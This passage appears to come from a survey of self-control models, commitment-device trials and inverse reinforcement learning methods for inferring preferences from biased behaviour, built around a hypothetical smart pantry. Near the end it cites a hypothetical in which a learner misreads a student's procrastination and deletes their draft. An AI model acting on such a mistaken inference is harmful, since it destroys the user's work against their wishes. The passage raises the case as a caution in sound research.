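Expectations like these may also explain how a gym-goer manages to exercise when they would rather go home. Suppose they could exercise at every step, and believe that if they skip today they will skip next time too. Today's session is worth −1, but the next one, seen from today, is worth −16/2 + 30/3 = +2. Because they expect today's choice to decide both, exercising is worth +1 in total. Ainslie compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating once but both do better if they keep cooperating. The other players are the person's own expected later motives, and he calls the resulting resolutions personal rules.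 If he is right, a single lapse can do lasting damage, because the person no longer expects to keep the rule.

### Planner and doer

The selves in the game just described exist at different times, but other economists have modeled a conflict between two selves that exist at the same time. In *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, Shefrin and Thaler (1977) divided a person into a farsighted planner, who cares about lifetime utility, and a doer, who cares only about the present. Shefrin (2025) describes the version published in 1981 as the first formal economic model of decisions made by two systems.

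The planner can hold the doer back through willpower, which is unpleasant, or through rules such as not keeping alcohol at home. In a simplified form, the planner maximizes the sum over all periods of

δ^t [u(c_t) − w_t],

where c_t is consumption in period t and w_t is the cost of the willpower needed to keep the doer from consuming more. If the doer has nothing more to consume, w_t is zero. How much self-control a person shows therefore depends on their circumstances, whereas β stays the same.

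The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background on the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2017) discusses a distinctive prediction of the planner-doer model about pensions. Suppose a worker saves 6% of their pay, and a new law puts 5% of their pay directly into a pension. In the standard model, the worker cuts their own saving to 1%, so the total stays the same. If life has only two periods, working and retirement, a present-biased worker does this too, because β affects how much they want to save but not which account the money goes into. In the planner-doer model, the pension removes most of the worker's need for willpower, so they can save more than 6% in total. The Academy cites a 2014 study by Chetty and colleagues as evidence that compulsory pensions do raise total saving. But total saving would also rise if workers never looked at their savings, so this is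 only weak evidence that willpower takes effort.

In this model, the person's real preference is the planner's. Shefrin and Thaler also suggested that the planner corresponds to the prefrontal cortex and the doer to the limbic system, an older part of the brain involved in emotion. Some brain-imaging research supports roughly this division, but it can't show that the planner's judgment is the one that should count.

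### The dual-self model

*A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2006) developed this idea into a model that applies beyond saving. A patient self interacts with a series of short-run selves, each of which exists for one period and chooses what to do in it. All the selves value outcomes within a period the same way, but only the patient self cares about later periods. Before each choice, the patient self can change what the short-run self wants, though the effort itself reduces utility for both.

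Fudenberg and Levine show that this game reduces to an ordinary problem with a single decision-maker. In the simplest version, the person maximizes the discounted sum of

u(a) − λ[u(a*) − u(a)],

where a is the action they choose and a* is the most pleasant action available at that moment. The expression in brackets is the pleasure they give up, and λ is the cost of self-control for each unit of it.

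To the patient self, eating the bag of Doritos from the earlier example is worth −4, and resisting it is worth −6λ because it means giving up 6 units of pleasure. The owner eats the bag if λ is above two-thirds, because −6λ is then lower than −4. In a single choice like this, someone with a given λ behaves exactly like a quasi-hyperbolic discounter with β = 1/(1 + λ). A λ of two-thirds corresponds to a β of 0.6, the value below which the owner ate the bag in the earlier calculation.

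The two models can also agree in more complicated settings. Fudenberg and Levine first consider someone who can spend all of their wealth at any time and whose utility grows with the logarithm of consumption. This person saves a fraction δ/(1 + λ(1 − δ)) of their wealth each period. With δ = 0.95, they spend 5% of it a year if self-control takes no effort (λ = 0) and 9.5% if λ = 1. If they can keep their wealth in a bank and take only pocket money to a nightclub, they have no temptation to resist and spend 5% again. They will then spend all of a small, unexpected gain in cash at the club, but save most of a similar gain in their bank account. Fudenberg and Levine point out that a quasi-hyperbolic discounter with the same bank would do the same, so this behavior isn't clear evidence for a second self.

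The models differ more clearly in how many solutions they have. In the standard economic applications, the quasi-hyperbolic model may have several, but the dual-self model has only one, because its short-run selves don't care about the future and so don't need to predict what later selves will do.

The dual-self model can also explain why people find temptation harder to resist when they are busy with another mental task, as Shiv and Fedorikhin found in a 1999 experiment. If willpower is a limited resource, each additional unit of self-control should cost more than the last, and an option that nobody chooses can then change the decision. Suppose the cost of self-control is a quarter of the square of the pleasure forgone. Fruit gives no pleasure and does no harm, while a cookie gives 2 units of pleasure now and causes 4 units of harm later. The person chooses the fruit, which is worth −1 after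 the cost of self-control, over the cookie, which is worth −2. If there is also a cake that gives 4 units of pleasure now and causes 8 units of harm later, the self-control needed to choose the fruit costs 4, so the fruit and the cake are each worth −4. The cookie is worth −3 (−2 for the cookie itself and −1 for resisting the cake), so the person eats the cookie. β alone can't produce this switch in a single choice.

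In the original model, the short-run self cares only about the current period, so a cookie that arrives in the next period doesn't tempt it at all. Whether a cookie five minutes away is tempting therefore depends on how long the modeler makes a period. Fudenberg and Levine address this problem in *Timing and Self-Control* (2012). It disappears if the short-run self cares at least a little about what comes next. The quasi-hyperbolic formula has a similar problem, because its single drop comes right after "the present," however long that is.

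As in the planner-doer model, the patient self's preferences count as the person's real ones. But self-control is a real burden on that self too. If a friend talks the owner into leaving the Doritos alone, the owner avoids the regret but still bears the burden of resisting.

### One self that dislikes temptation

In 2001, Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed that a model of temptation doesn't need a second self. They assumed one person with consistent preferences who cares about which options are available, including the ones they don't choose. The value of a menu A to this person is

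U(A) = max over x in A of {u(x) − [max over y in A of v(y) − v(x)]}.

Here u(x) is how good option x is when it is the only one available, and v(x) is how tempting it is. The part in square brackets is the utility lost by resisting the most tempting option on the menu.

Ericson and Laibson illustrate the model with someone who can exercise or take a nap. If the nap is only mildly tempting, they exercise even when both options are available. But turning down the nap is unpleasant, so they would pay to remove that option even though they were never going to choose it. A present-biased person would pay to remove the nap only if this changed what they did.

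The dual-self model makes the same prediction, as we'd expect, since its simplest version satisfies Gul and Pesendorfer's assumptions. In the dual-self model, the most tempting option is always the one that would be most pleasant right now. Gul and Pesendorfer don't restrict v in this way, so their model also covers someone who feels a strong pull to check their phone but doesn't enjoy doing it.

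Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, combines the two models by giving an impulsive system and a deliberate one separate reward functions, r₁ and r₂. The person maximizes r₂(a) − λ[r₁(a*) − r₁(a)], where a* is now the option with the highest r₁. Suppose a donut has r₁ = 1 and r₂ = −1, and a kale smoothie has r₁ = 0 and r₂ = 1. The person chooses the smoothie today if λ is at most 2. If the impulsive system gives tomorrow's snack half weight and the deliberate system gives it full weight, the person orders the smoothie for tomorrow when λ is at most 4. Someone with λ = 3 therefore eats a donut today but orders a smoothie for tomorrow, which is the same reversal that present bias produces.

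Peysakhovich considers it an advantage that such models give one clear answer about whether a change makes someone better off. But he gets this answer by assuming that the deliberate system's rewards are the person's true utility. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, there is no disagreement to settle, because the person has the same preferences over menus at all times. The person's real preference is U, which includes the discomfort of resisting temptation, so giving in can be the best choice available rather than a mistake.

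This matters for the smart pantry. The table compares two owners, one with β = 0.5 and one without present bias whose disutility from resisting is λ = 1. Both eat the Doritos whenever there is a bag in the house. For the present-biased owner, the table gives the long-run self's values.

| Owner | No bag in the house | Has a bag and eats it | Has a bag and resists it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present bias, β = 0.5 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
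| Cost of resisting, λ = 1 | 0 | −4 | −6 |

The pantry would help either owner by not buying the Doritos. But if it bought them and then persuaded the owner not to eat them, the present-biased owner would be 4 units better off and the other 2 units worse off. A record of empty bags can't show which owner the pantry has.

A full bag can be misleading too. An owner with λ = 0.5 never eats the Doritos, because resisting makes them 3 units worse off and eating would make them 4 units worse off. The pantry might infer that the bag does no harm, although the owner bears that 3-unit loss every evening the bag is in the cupboard. Some people may be glad to have it there, since they could take pride in resisting, as Ericson and Laibson mention. To find out whether the owner wants the bag there, the pantry would have to let them decide in advance whether to have it in the house, and see what they would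 give up to keep it out.

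## Commitment devices and what the demand for them reveals

An owner who gives something up to keep Doritos out of the house is using a commitment device, an arrangement by which a person restricts or penalizes their own later choices. The simplest kind removes an option, as when someone buys a pint of ice cream instead of a gallon. Another kind leaves the option open but attaches a penalty to it. In lecture slides, Laibson (2018) gives the example of a researcher who promises to pay three colleagues $1,000 each if a draft isn't finished by 11:59 p.m. on Friday. A delay can also work, because present bias favors only what is immediate. If a website blocker takes a day to switch off, a person tempted tonight gains nothing tonight by switching it off. Finally, people can delegate the choice, for example by taking a job with a compulsory pension.

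An exponential discounter who faces no temptation would never pay for a commitment device, because their plans don't change and an extra option is either useful or harmless to them. Laibson's slides include an example of someone who would pay. Effort e has a disutility of e²/2 today and brings a benefit of e later, so the long-run self wants e = 1, for a net benefit of 0.5. On the day, a present-biased person maximizes βe − e²/2 and exerts only e = β. If they foresee this, they will want something that holds them to e = 1.

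The gain from being held to the task is (1 − β)²/2. That is a quarter of the task's value when β = 0.5, but only 1% when β = 0.9. A mildly biased person who fully understands their bias therefore has little reason to pay for a commitment device, and a naive person sees no need for one. People may also pay for commitment just to avoid having to resist temptation, as in Gul and Pesendorfer's model, so even a clear wish for commitment doesn't show which kind of conflict a person foresees.

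### Three field trials

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin surveyed 1,777 current and former clients of a Philippine bank and offered 710 of them an account that blocked withdrawals until a date or an amount the client had chosen. In all, 202 people (28%) opened one. Women whose answers to hypothetical questions suggested present bias were more likely to open one, as the theory predicts. The account increased savings by 81% on average, but half of those who opened one never made a second deposit. Of the 62 who chose a target amount, six reached it within a year.

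A locked account also keeps money away from other people. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines* reports that married women with little bargaining power at home spent 1,457 pesos more on things like sewing machines and kitchen appliances when offered the account. Some of them may have wanted to protect the money from their husbands' plans rather than from their own impulses.

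That motive is less plausible for smoking. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) tested a contract in which smokers paid into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. They got their money back if they passed; otherwise it went to charity. Of the 781 smokers offered the contract, 83 (11%) signed. By the end they had staked an average of about 550 pesos ($11), roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes over those six months. In a surprise test six months later, when no money was at stake, people who had been offered the contract were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, in which 9% to 15% passed.

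Two thirds of the signers failed the first test, however, and lost their deposits. The contract itself probably didn't produce the whole effect, either. In the largest wave of the trial, 11.5% of the people offered the contract passed the surprise test, compared with 8.5% of the control group, if everyone who missed the test counts as a smoker. Only about nine of the 49 signers in that wave passed. Even if none of them would have quit otherwise, they account for less than two points of the three-point gap. The rest of the gap came from smokers who had turned the contract down, so either the offer alone prompted some people to quit or part of the gap was chance.

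John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, studied more closely why people break such contracts. Bank marketers in the Philippines visited people with a large upcoming expense, such as school fees, and helped them write a savings plan. They then offered half of the participants an account that made the plan binding. Clients chose their own penalty, with a minimum of 150 or 250 pesos, and lost it if they fell three installments behind. The marketers offered a quarter of the participants a locked account like the one in the earlier trial, and the rest were a control group.

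Of the people offered the binding plan, 27% accepted it, and 42% of those offered the locked account accepted that. By the dates in their plans, the control group had saved an average of 27 pesos at the bank. On average, people offered the locked account had saved 148 pesos more than the control group, and people offered the binding plan had saved 429 pesos more, about three days' wages. But 55% of the clients with binding plans defaulted, and most of those who defaulted lost about a day's wages and had saved little or nothing.

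Bad luck doesn't explain these defaults well. Emergencies such as illness or flood damage hit about 3% of the participants a week, which would have spread the defaults over the whole period. Instead, 35 of the 63 defaulters made no deposit at all after opening the account. John's explanation is that people underestimated their present bias and chose penalties that were too small. (Four in five chose the minimum.)

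Suppose making a deposit reduces utility by 10 units now and increases it by 15 later. On the day, someone with β = 0.5 values the benefit at 7.5, so they will deposit only if the penalty for skipping it exceeds 2.5. If they expect their β to be 0.6, they think they will value the benefit at 9 and choose a penalty just above 1. They then skip the deposit and incur the penalty, which leaves them worse off than if they had made no commitment. In this model, even slight naivete is enough to cause a default. A fully sophisticated person would choose a sufficient penalty or, if that looked too risky, not commit at all.

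The participants' answers fit this account. Among those who showed present bias, people who said they felt strongly tempted were less likely to sign up. The measure is rough, based partly on a question about hypothetical restaurant vouchers. Some clients may also have signed up simply because they found it hard to refuse a marketer in their home. But the contract suited many of the others, and two thirds of those who completed their plans asked for another.

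### The cost of losing flexibility

Laibson (2015), in *Why Don't Present-Biased Agents Make Commitments?*, observes that people rarely buy commitment devices, though these should be easy to sell if present bias is common and people are at least partly aware of it. In his model of procrastination, demand depends on how much the value of a person's time varies, how much they lose by delaying, how naive they are and what the device costs. With realistic numbers, the expected benefits of commitment often don't justify buying it, so he considers demand for it a special case.

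Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, show how uncertainty alone can have this effect. Suppose a gym visit brings a later benefit of 0.8, and the effort it takes on any day, measured on the same scale, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The long-run self would go whenever the effort is below 0.8, but with β = 0.8 the person goes only when it is below 0.64. A contract that forced them to go every day would gain an average of 0.08 on the 16% of days when they wrongly stay home, and lose an average of 0.1 on the 20% of days when staying home is right. Averaged over all days, the loss is larger than the gain (0.020 against 0.013), so a person who knows their own bias exactly should refuse the contract. With β = 0.5, they wrongly stay home on 40% of days, and the contract is well worth having.

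A small fine leaves both of them worse off. If each missed visit costs 0.1, payable later, the person with β = 0.8 loses about 0.018 a day overall and the person with β = 0.5 loses about 0.036, because the fine changes few of their decisions and they often have to pay it. The more biased person therefore has more reason both to want a strict contract and to refuse a lenient one.

A contract can also leave some choices open. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) studied people who want to save but whose needs vary in ways nobody else can check. As John summarizes their result, the best contract includes a minimum amount to save in each period. Imagine someone with β = 0.8 who has $100 a week. Their long-run self would spend $33 in an ordinary week and $50 in an expensive one, but in the moment they spend $38 and $56 (if utility is logarithmic and spending matters twice as much in an expensive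 week). A rule that they must save at least $50 lowers their spending in expensive weeks to the $50 their long-run self would choose, without affecting ordinary weeks. A fixed allowance couldn't match what their long-run self would spend in both kinds of week.

The stronger effect of John's binding plan is consistent with this result, since the plan required regular deposits while the locked account only prevented withdrawals. But the theory assumes that people can't break the rule, and most of John's clients broke theirs.

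### Contracts to exercise less

Theory therefore predicts little demand for commitment, but the trials found a good deal. Carrera and colleagues suspected that some of this apparent demand was not really for commitment. They offered 1,248 members of an American gym a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The second option can never pay more, so the usual reason to choose it is to put pressure on oneself to go. It was chosen by 49% of participants. With a threshold of eight visits, 64% chose the conditional payment, and with 16 visits, 32% did.

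The same people could also choose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they stayed below the threshold. Between 27% and 34% chose the conditional payment, and nearly half of those who had committed to more visits also committed to fewer at the same threshold, though no self-control problem calls for both. The participants weren't just careless, since less than 2% chose $0 over a larger sum in a check. They also understood the difference between the contracts, because frequent gym-goers correctly thought they were more likely to meet the one for more visits and less likely to meet the one for fewer.

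One explanation is that people make mistakes because the contracts are hard to evaluate. Mistakes inflate the demand for anything unpopular. If 5% of people really want a contract and 10% of all choices are mistakes, then 14% will take it (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1). Another explanation is that some people like to say yes, or assume that anyone offering a contract has a good reason. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but either would make the same people accept both contracts.

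To test whether the contracts at least attracted the right people, the researchers told some participants how often they had actually gone to the gym and that members tend to overestimate their visits. This should have made them more aware of their present bias, but demand for the contracts to exercise more fell by 8 percentage points as a result. The example of the small fine would lead us to expect this.

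Carrera and colleagues also used a measure that relies less on a single yes-or-no choice. They asked people how many visits they expected to make if they were paid for each one, and how much they valued that payment scheme. Someone who expects eight visits should value an extra dollar per visit at about $8. If they value it at more, the premium presumably reflects a wish for an incentive to go more often. On average, participants valued an additional visit by their future selves at $1.78 to $3.00, and the information about past visits raised this premium. People with a higher premium were hardly more likely to choose the commitment contracts, even when the researchers looked only at those who had committed to more visits and not to fewer.

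The contract for 12 visits added 3.5 visits among people who had wanted it and 4.0 among those who hadn't. But 35% of the people who chose a contract missed its threshold, and the researchers estimate that buyers ended up worse off by the equivalent of $8 to $19 on average. These contracts put the researchers' money at risk rather than the participants' own, which tends to increase take-up. The smokers who staked their own cigarette money were probably more serious about committing.

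### Digital tools

Many of today's commitment devices are digital. Lyngs and colleagues reviewed 367 tools for digital self-control. According to the summary of their review in *SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Rao and colleagues, 2023), about half of the tools in the Chrome store hid or toned down distracting features, such as Facebook's newsfeed, and about 60% of those on Google Play blocked apps.

It is hard to choose how strict a commitment device should be. Apple's Screen Time lets people dismiss their own limit with a tap, while the Freedom app can block a website with no way around it. Stricter tools reduce use more, but people get frustrated and abandon them. Users of HabitLab, which offers interventions of varying difficulty, tend to start with hard ones and drift toward easier ones while still hoping to go back to the hard ones, much as someone partly naive about their own present bias would.

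Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested limits that people set on their own phone use. SwitchTube tested a restriction that people could lift at any moment without penalty. For three weeks, 46 people who wanted to change how they used YouTube watched videos through a special app. One version of the app opened with recommendations and played the next video automatically. Another opened with a search bar and had no autoplay. A third let people switch between the two.

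Participants rated the switchable version highest for how well it fit their personal goals, at 5.3 out of 7, compared with 4.8 for the search version and 4.3 for the version with recommendations. Only the gaps between the version with recommendations and the other two were statistically significant. Participants always used the switchable version last, so practice could explain some of its advantage. The recommendations were also deliberately made worse by adding the word "viral" to every search.

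People used the switch a median of 8.5 times in the week, and not always because their resolve had failed. Some first searched for a particular video without distractions, then turned on the recommendations to find related ones. The restriction did not reduce viewing. People watched a median of 145 minutes a week with the search version and 117 with the recommendations, yet several said their time with the search version felt better spent.

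### What a learner can infer

Suppose the smart pantry offers to lock the snack cupboard after 9 p.m. If the owner accepts, the pantry has some evidence that they expect to want snacks they would rather not eat. It could check for politeness or confusion by also offering to lock up the fruit, although the gym experiment suggests that a sensible pair of answers wouldn't rule out either. It would learn more by asking how much the lock is worth to the owner, especially if it could average the answers of many owners, because random errors tend to cancel out in amounts but not in yes-or-no choices. Such data can also help estimate β. Even a sincere yes doesn't show that the lock is strong enough, since the people who defaulted in John's study had chosen their own penalties.

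The pantry learns much less if the owner refuses the lock. The owner may have no present bias, or may have one without having noticed. They may also know that they would break the lock, or want to be able to feed an unexpected guest. A refusal therefore doesn't establish that they approve of what they eat at midnight.

A single override is ambiguous, but timing can help explain it. An owner who opens the cupboard every night from the first probably chose too weak a lock, and the savers who quit right after opening their accounts seem to have made the same mistake. A single override in the third month is more likely to have been for a guest. The pantry could also offer to lift the lock starting tomorrow. An owner who accepts is acting on more than tonight's craving, and may have found that the rule doesn't suit them. An assistant asked to hold someone to a plan could use the same test, except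 when the reason for changing the plan can't wait until tomorrow.

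## Algorithms that infer utilities and discounting together

Few systems can offer a person a way to lock in a choice and see whether they accept it. Most preference learners have only a record of past behavior, which depends on both what someone values and how they discount it. Evans and colleagues proposed inferring both at once. They wrote a program that simulates the choices of a person with given utilities, beliefs and discounting, then searched for the settings that best explain the observed choices.

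### A walk to lunch

In their example, a hungry person moves one square at a time on a small map with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. Alice takes the shortest route to the cafe, which passes the second donut shop, and at the last moment she goes in for a donut. This is odd whichever she prefers, because if she preferred donuts she would have gone to the nearer branch, and if she preferred the cafe she would have kept walking. Beth starts from the same place but takes a longer route to the cafe that avoids the second donut shop.

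People in the model choose by the Boltzmann rule, with noise parameter α, and discount hyperbolically, so utility that arrives d steps from now has weight 1/(1 + kd). Each restaurant gives one utility on arrival and another a step later, so a donut can be pleasant at first and regrettable afterward. The expected utility of taking action a in position s, seen from d steps away, is

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)],

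where s′ is the next position, a′ is the action the person expects to take there, and E means the average over what might happen.

Naive and sophisticated people differ only in how they predict a′. A naive person applies the choice rule with the delay d + 1, so they assume their later self will value the options as they do now. A sophisticated person resets the delay to 0. Everyone's actual choices use d = 0, so only the sophisticated person predicts their own later choices correctly.

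To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose k = 1 and there is no noise. A donut gives 8 units on arrival and −4 a step later, while the cafe gives nothing on arrival and 18 a step later. The nearer donut shop is two steps from the start and the farther one is three. The cafe is two steps beyond the farther shop, and the longer route adds two more steps.

| Option | Value at the start | Value at the second donut shop |
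|---|---|---|
| Nearer donut shop | 1.67 | |
| Second donut shop | 1.20 | 6.0 |
| Cafe by the short route | 2.57 | 4.5 |
| Cafe by the long route | 2.00 | |

At the start, the naive person likes the short route to the cafe best. They expect to walk past the donuts because they value the cafe at 2.57 and a donut at 1.20. When they reach the donuts, a donut is worth 6 to them and the cafe 4.5, so they eat the donut. The sophisticated person foresees that the short route would end in a donut, worth 1.20 to them at the start, so they take the long route. If the long route were closed, they would go to the nearer donut shop.

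### From the walk back to the preferences

Suppose a learner knows everything in this example except the cafe's delayed utility. If Alice is naive, that utility must be above 11.7, or she would have gone to the nearer donut shop, and below 24, or she would have walked on to the cafe. If Beth is sophisticated, it must be between 15 and 24. These ranges depend on k. With k = 2, the donut is more tempting, and Beth's range becomes about 17 to 47. The learner therefore can't infer the utility and the discounting separately.

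Evans and colleagues use Bayesian inference for this. Each hypothesis combines utilities, beliefs about which shops are open, k, α and a type of person (not discounting, naive or sophisticated). Its posterior probability is proportional to its prior probability times the probability that such a person would have taken the observed steps. The priors are uniform within fixed limits. The program divides each range into a list of values and checks every combination.

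From Alice's walk, the algorithm infers that she is either naive or very erratic. If she is naive, she must like the cafe more than the donut shop, but not by too much. Beth's walk has another possible explanation if the noodle shop is closed. She may have wanted noodles, not known it was closed, and settled for the cafe.

In a third example, the same person eats donuts at two lunches and goes to the cafe for another, by Beth's long route. The model gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the cafe, even though they chose donuts more often, because a donut lover would have no reason to take the detour. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and treats the detour as noise. The 0.59 would be higher if the prior made very erratic behavior less likely.

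### Comparison with human judges

Alice and Beth are fictional and have no true preferences to check the model's inferences against, so Evans and colleagues compared those inferences with people's judgments.

In the first experiment, 120 people saw two lunches at which Alice or Beth went to the cafe, then rated four explanations of her walk. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth. Explanations such as wanting variety or enjoying a long walk scored lower.

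In the second experiment, participants saw no earlier lunches and explained the walk in their own words, with 31 people explaining Alice's and 40 explaining Beth's. The model and the participants agreed on the three most likely of four kinds of explanation. Temptation ranked below mistaken beliefs (such as Alice not knowing that the nearer donut shop was open) and ordinary preferences (such as Alice liking the second shop better). In the model, temptation ranked lower because it explains the walk only within a narrow range of utilities. With the invented numbers above, if the cafe's utility were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, only about 12% of the values would produce Alice's walk.

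In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three lunches, and 54% judged that the person preferred the cafe. This is close to the model's 0.59 but only weakly supports it, because 27 of 50 people is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. The paper gives a 95% margin of 7 points, but that is the standard error for a sample of 50, and the margin should be about 14. Also, the share of people who reach a conclusion is a different quantity from one observer's confidence in it.

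The experiments show only that people find such inferences natural, so the inferences could still be wrong. If people are too ready to see temptation in others, a model that matches their judgments will make the same mistake. The small map also makes it easy to overlook how much computation the method needs. With eight unknowns and ten possible values for each, there are 100 million combinations, and the program has to work out a plan for every one. Evans and colleagues call for more realistic settings and a better standard than human judgment. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that work of this kind also assumes a person's way of choosing stays fixed, so the modeled person can't learn from past choices.

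### Inferring two reward functions

Peysakhovich applied the same idea to his model of an impulsive and a deliberate system, in which only the impulsive one likes donuts. He placed a donut and a kale smoothie on a grid and simulated people starting from each of the other squares. Self-control took a lot of effort (λ = 5), and each step of delay reduced a reward's weight by 40% for the impulsive system and 1% for the deliberate one. People who started next to the donut ate it, but those who started in a far corner walked around it to the smoothie.

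Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes a single consistent reward function, inferred that these people liked donuts. An assistant using this result would have given them a donut rather than nothing, leaving them worse off by the deliberate system's standards. With the correct two-system model, the algorithm inferred that only the impulsive system liked donuts.

The correct model had to be quite specific, down to whether the impulsive system anticipates that the deliberate system will overrule it later. If it doesn't, it expects to get the donut soon, so every step away from the donut takes self-control, and the person stays well away from it. When Peysakhovich fitted this version to people whose impulsive system did anticipate being overruled, it made the same mistake as the ordinary method. The opposite mismatch still gave the right order of preferences. The test conditions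 were also favorable, since the algorithm had 50 walks from each starting square and knew the true discount rates. Even so, search methods that improve an answer gradually got stuck on poor ones.

### Inferring discounting from known rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) treats the rewards as known and only the discount function as unknown. One simulated person decides, moment by moment, whether to spend income or invest it at a changing interest rate. Another moves along a line between a small reward nearby and a large one farther away.

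The learner records when the person switches from one action to another. The two actions must be equally valuable to the person at that moment, so the learner searches for the discount function that makes their values equal at every recorded switch. In both simulations, the best fit was close to the function that had generated the data, even with some random error in the switching times. Schultheis and colleagues planned to test the method on people next.

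This could work in a laboratory, where the experimenter sets the rewards, but a pantry couldn't use it to learn how much its owner values Doritos. The pantry could measure its owner's discounting in a game, but the result would be only a rough guide to how the owner discounts snacks.

The method also doesn't describe the usual kind of present bias, in which someone plans to save and then spends because they measure delay afresh at each choice, as Alice does. Schultheis and colleagues measure delay from the beginning of the task. Their simulated people discount because a reward might disappear, and they become more patient the longer it remains available. They spend first and invest later, as they could have planned from the start.

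### Known and mistaken biases

It might seem that the best person to learn from would be one with no bias at all. But suppose the pantry knows that a bag of Doritos gives 6 units of pleasure and wants to know whether the later harm is 8 or 10. An unbiased owner leaves the bag alone either way, so their behavior reveals nothing. An owner with β = 0.7 eats it if the harm is 8 (6 − 5.6 = 0.4) and leaves it if the harm is 10 (6 − 7 = −1). If the pantry knows their β and they choose without noise, one evening is enough to tell. (Bias can also hide a difference. If the harm were either 5 or 7, only the unbiased owner's behavior would show which.)

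In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied this effect by simulating people with eight kinds of irrationality, including hyperbolic discounting. In small random decision problems, seven of the eight kinds made rewards easier to infer than perfect rationality did, at least at their most informative strength. The learner knew the kind of irrationality and its strength.

They found the same in a driving simulation with four possible sets of preferences. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever they wanted, so the learner gave the true preferences a probability of about 25%, no better than a guess. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and the learner then typically gave the true preferences a probability of about 50%. Here too the mistakes depended on what the driver wanted,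 although short planning isn't the same as present bias.

This changes if the learner has the wrong model. When Chan and colleagues had the learner assume Boltzmann rationality, its conclusions could be worse than its prior, so it would have done better to ignore the behavior. In one example, a shortsighted person walks to a small reward because a larger one is too far ahead for them to consider, and the learner infers that the small one is nearly as good.

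Learners that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than learners that assumed Boltzmann rationality. This is encouraging, since a learner will rarely have someone's exact β, but assuming the right kind of bias doesn't always help much. In the earlier Doritos example, a learner that assumed the average β of 0.91 still inferred that an owner with a β of 0.5 was better off eating the bag.

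Correcting for the wrong bias can lead a system to act absurdly. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. A learner that attributes this to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

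### Learning the bias from data

The methods described so far need someone to list the possible biases in advance, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that the list would have to cover the biases that matter. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the bias instead. They trained a neural network to imitate a person's planning by predicting the person's actions from a map and a set of rewards. They then inferred the rewards on a new map by adjusting them until the network's predictions matched what the person did there.

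This can't work without some further assumption, because any behavior is consistent with any rewards if the model of planning is flexible enough. Someone who always reaches the best reward could be trying to reach the worst one and failing every time. One version of the method therefore started with 7,000 examples in which the rewards were known. Another had no known rewards but started with a network trained to plan rationally, on the assumption that people are roughly rational. Without that starting point, the second version obtained almost none of the available reward.

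The table shows results for simulated hyperbolic discounters on 14-by-14 grids. Each figure is the percentage of the maximum reward that a perfect planner would obtain using the inferred rewards.

| Simulated person | Network assuming perfect rationality | Network assuming Boltzmann rationality | Network that learned the bias from known rewards | Exact rational planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 86 | 74 | 91 | 96 |
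| Sophisticated | 88 | 77 | 92 | 97 |
| Naive, with noise | 53 | 77 | 99 | 48 |
| Sophisticated, with noise | 52 | 75 | 99 | 48 |

Shah and colleagues were pessimistic about these results because the networks planned imprecisely. For a perfectly rational person, the networks that learned the planning obtained about 87% and an exact planner obtained 98%. Shah and colleagues judged this loss larger than the gain from learning the bias. The exact planner also wins in the first two rows, although it ignores the bias. But learning does much better in the last two rows, and real people are noisy. A planner can also score well on this measure by finding the best square on the map while misjudging the others. Outside a simulation, the greater difficulty is getting the known rewards. They would have to come from situations where everyone agrees about what the person wants, and the person would have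 to show the same bias there as elsewhere.

### Evidence from real people

This research relies heavily on simulation because, as Chan and colleagues explain, a researcher needs the true reward function to check an inferred one. Asking people for it doesn't solve this, because their answers may be biased too. Tests on real people are still scarce in 2025 and 2026, and they cover only parts of the problem.

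*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest in method. Its algorithm infers a reward function and how many steps ahead people plan in each situation, using data from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 playing a driving game. It predicted the exact next action 65% of the time in the crossing task and 72% in the driving game, compared with 55% and 63% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. The crossing task described each moment with 113 numbers, too many for the kind of enumeration Evans and colleagues used. But the algorithm has no discount function of the kind that produces preference reversals, and driving for a few seconds involves little temptation. The inferred rewards were also consistent with those of the standard method, so the better model of planning improved the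 predictions without much changing the estimate of what people wanted.

Economists have gone further with discounting. They estimate utilities from sequences of decisions with dynamic discrete choice models, which *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows have the same structure as standard inverse reinforcement learning. Fang and Wang added quasi-hyperbolic discounting to these models in 2015 to study decisions about mammograms. Mahajan, Michel and Tarozzi (2026) use the demand for insecticide-treated bed nets to estimate preferences together with the proportions of time-consistent, naive and sophisticated people. Their method infers utilities and discounting together from consequential choices, but only under conditions that the data can't fully check, and for naive people it yields a range of possible preferences instead of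 a single answer. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) has a similar difficulty because its method depends on people foreseeing their own bias.

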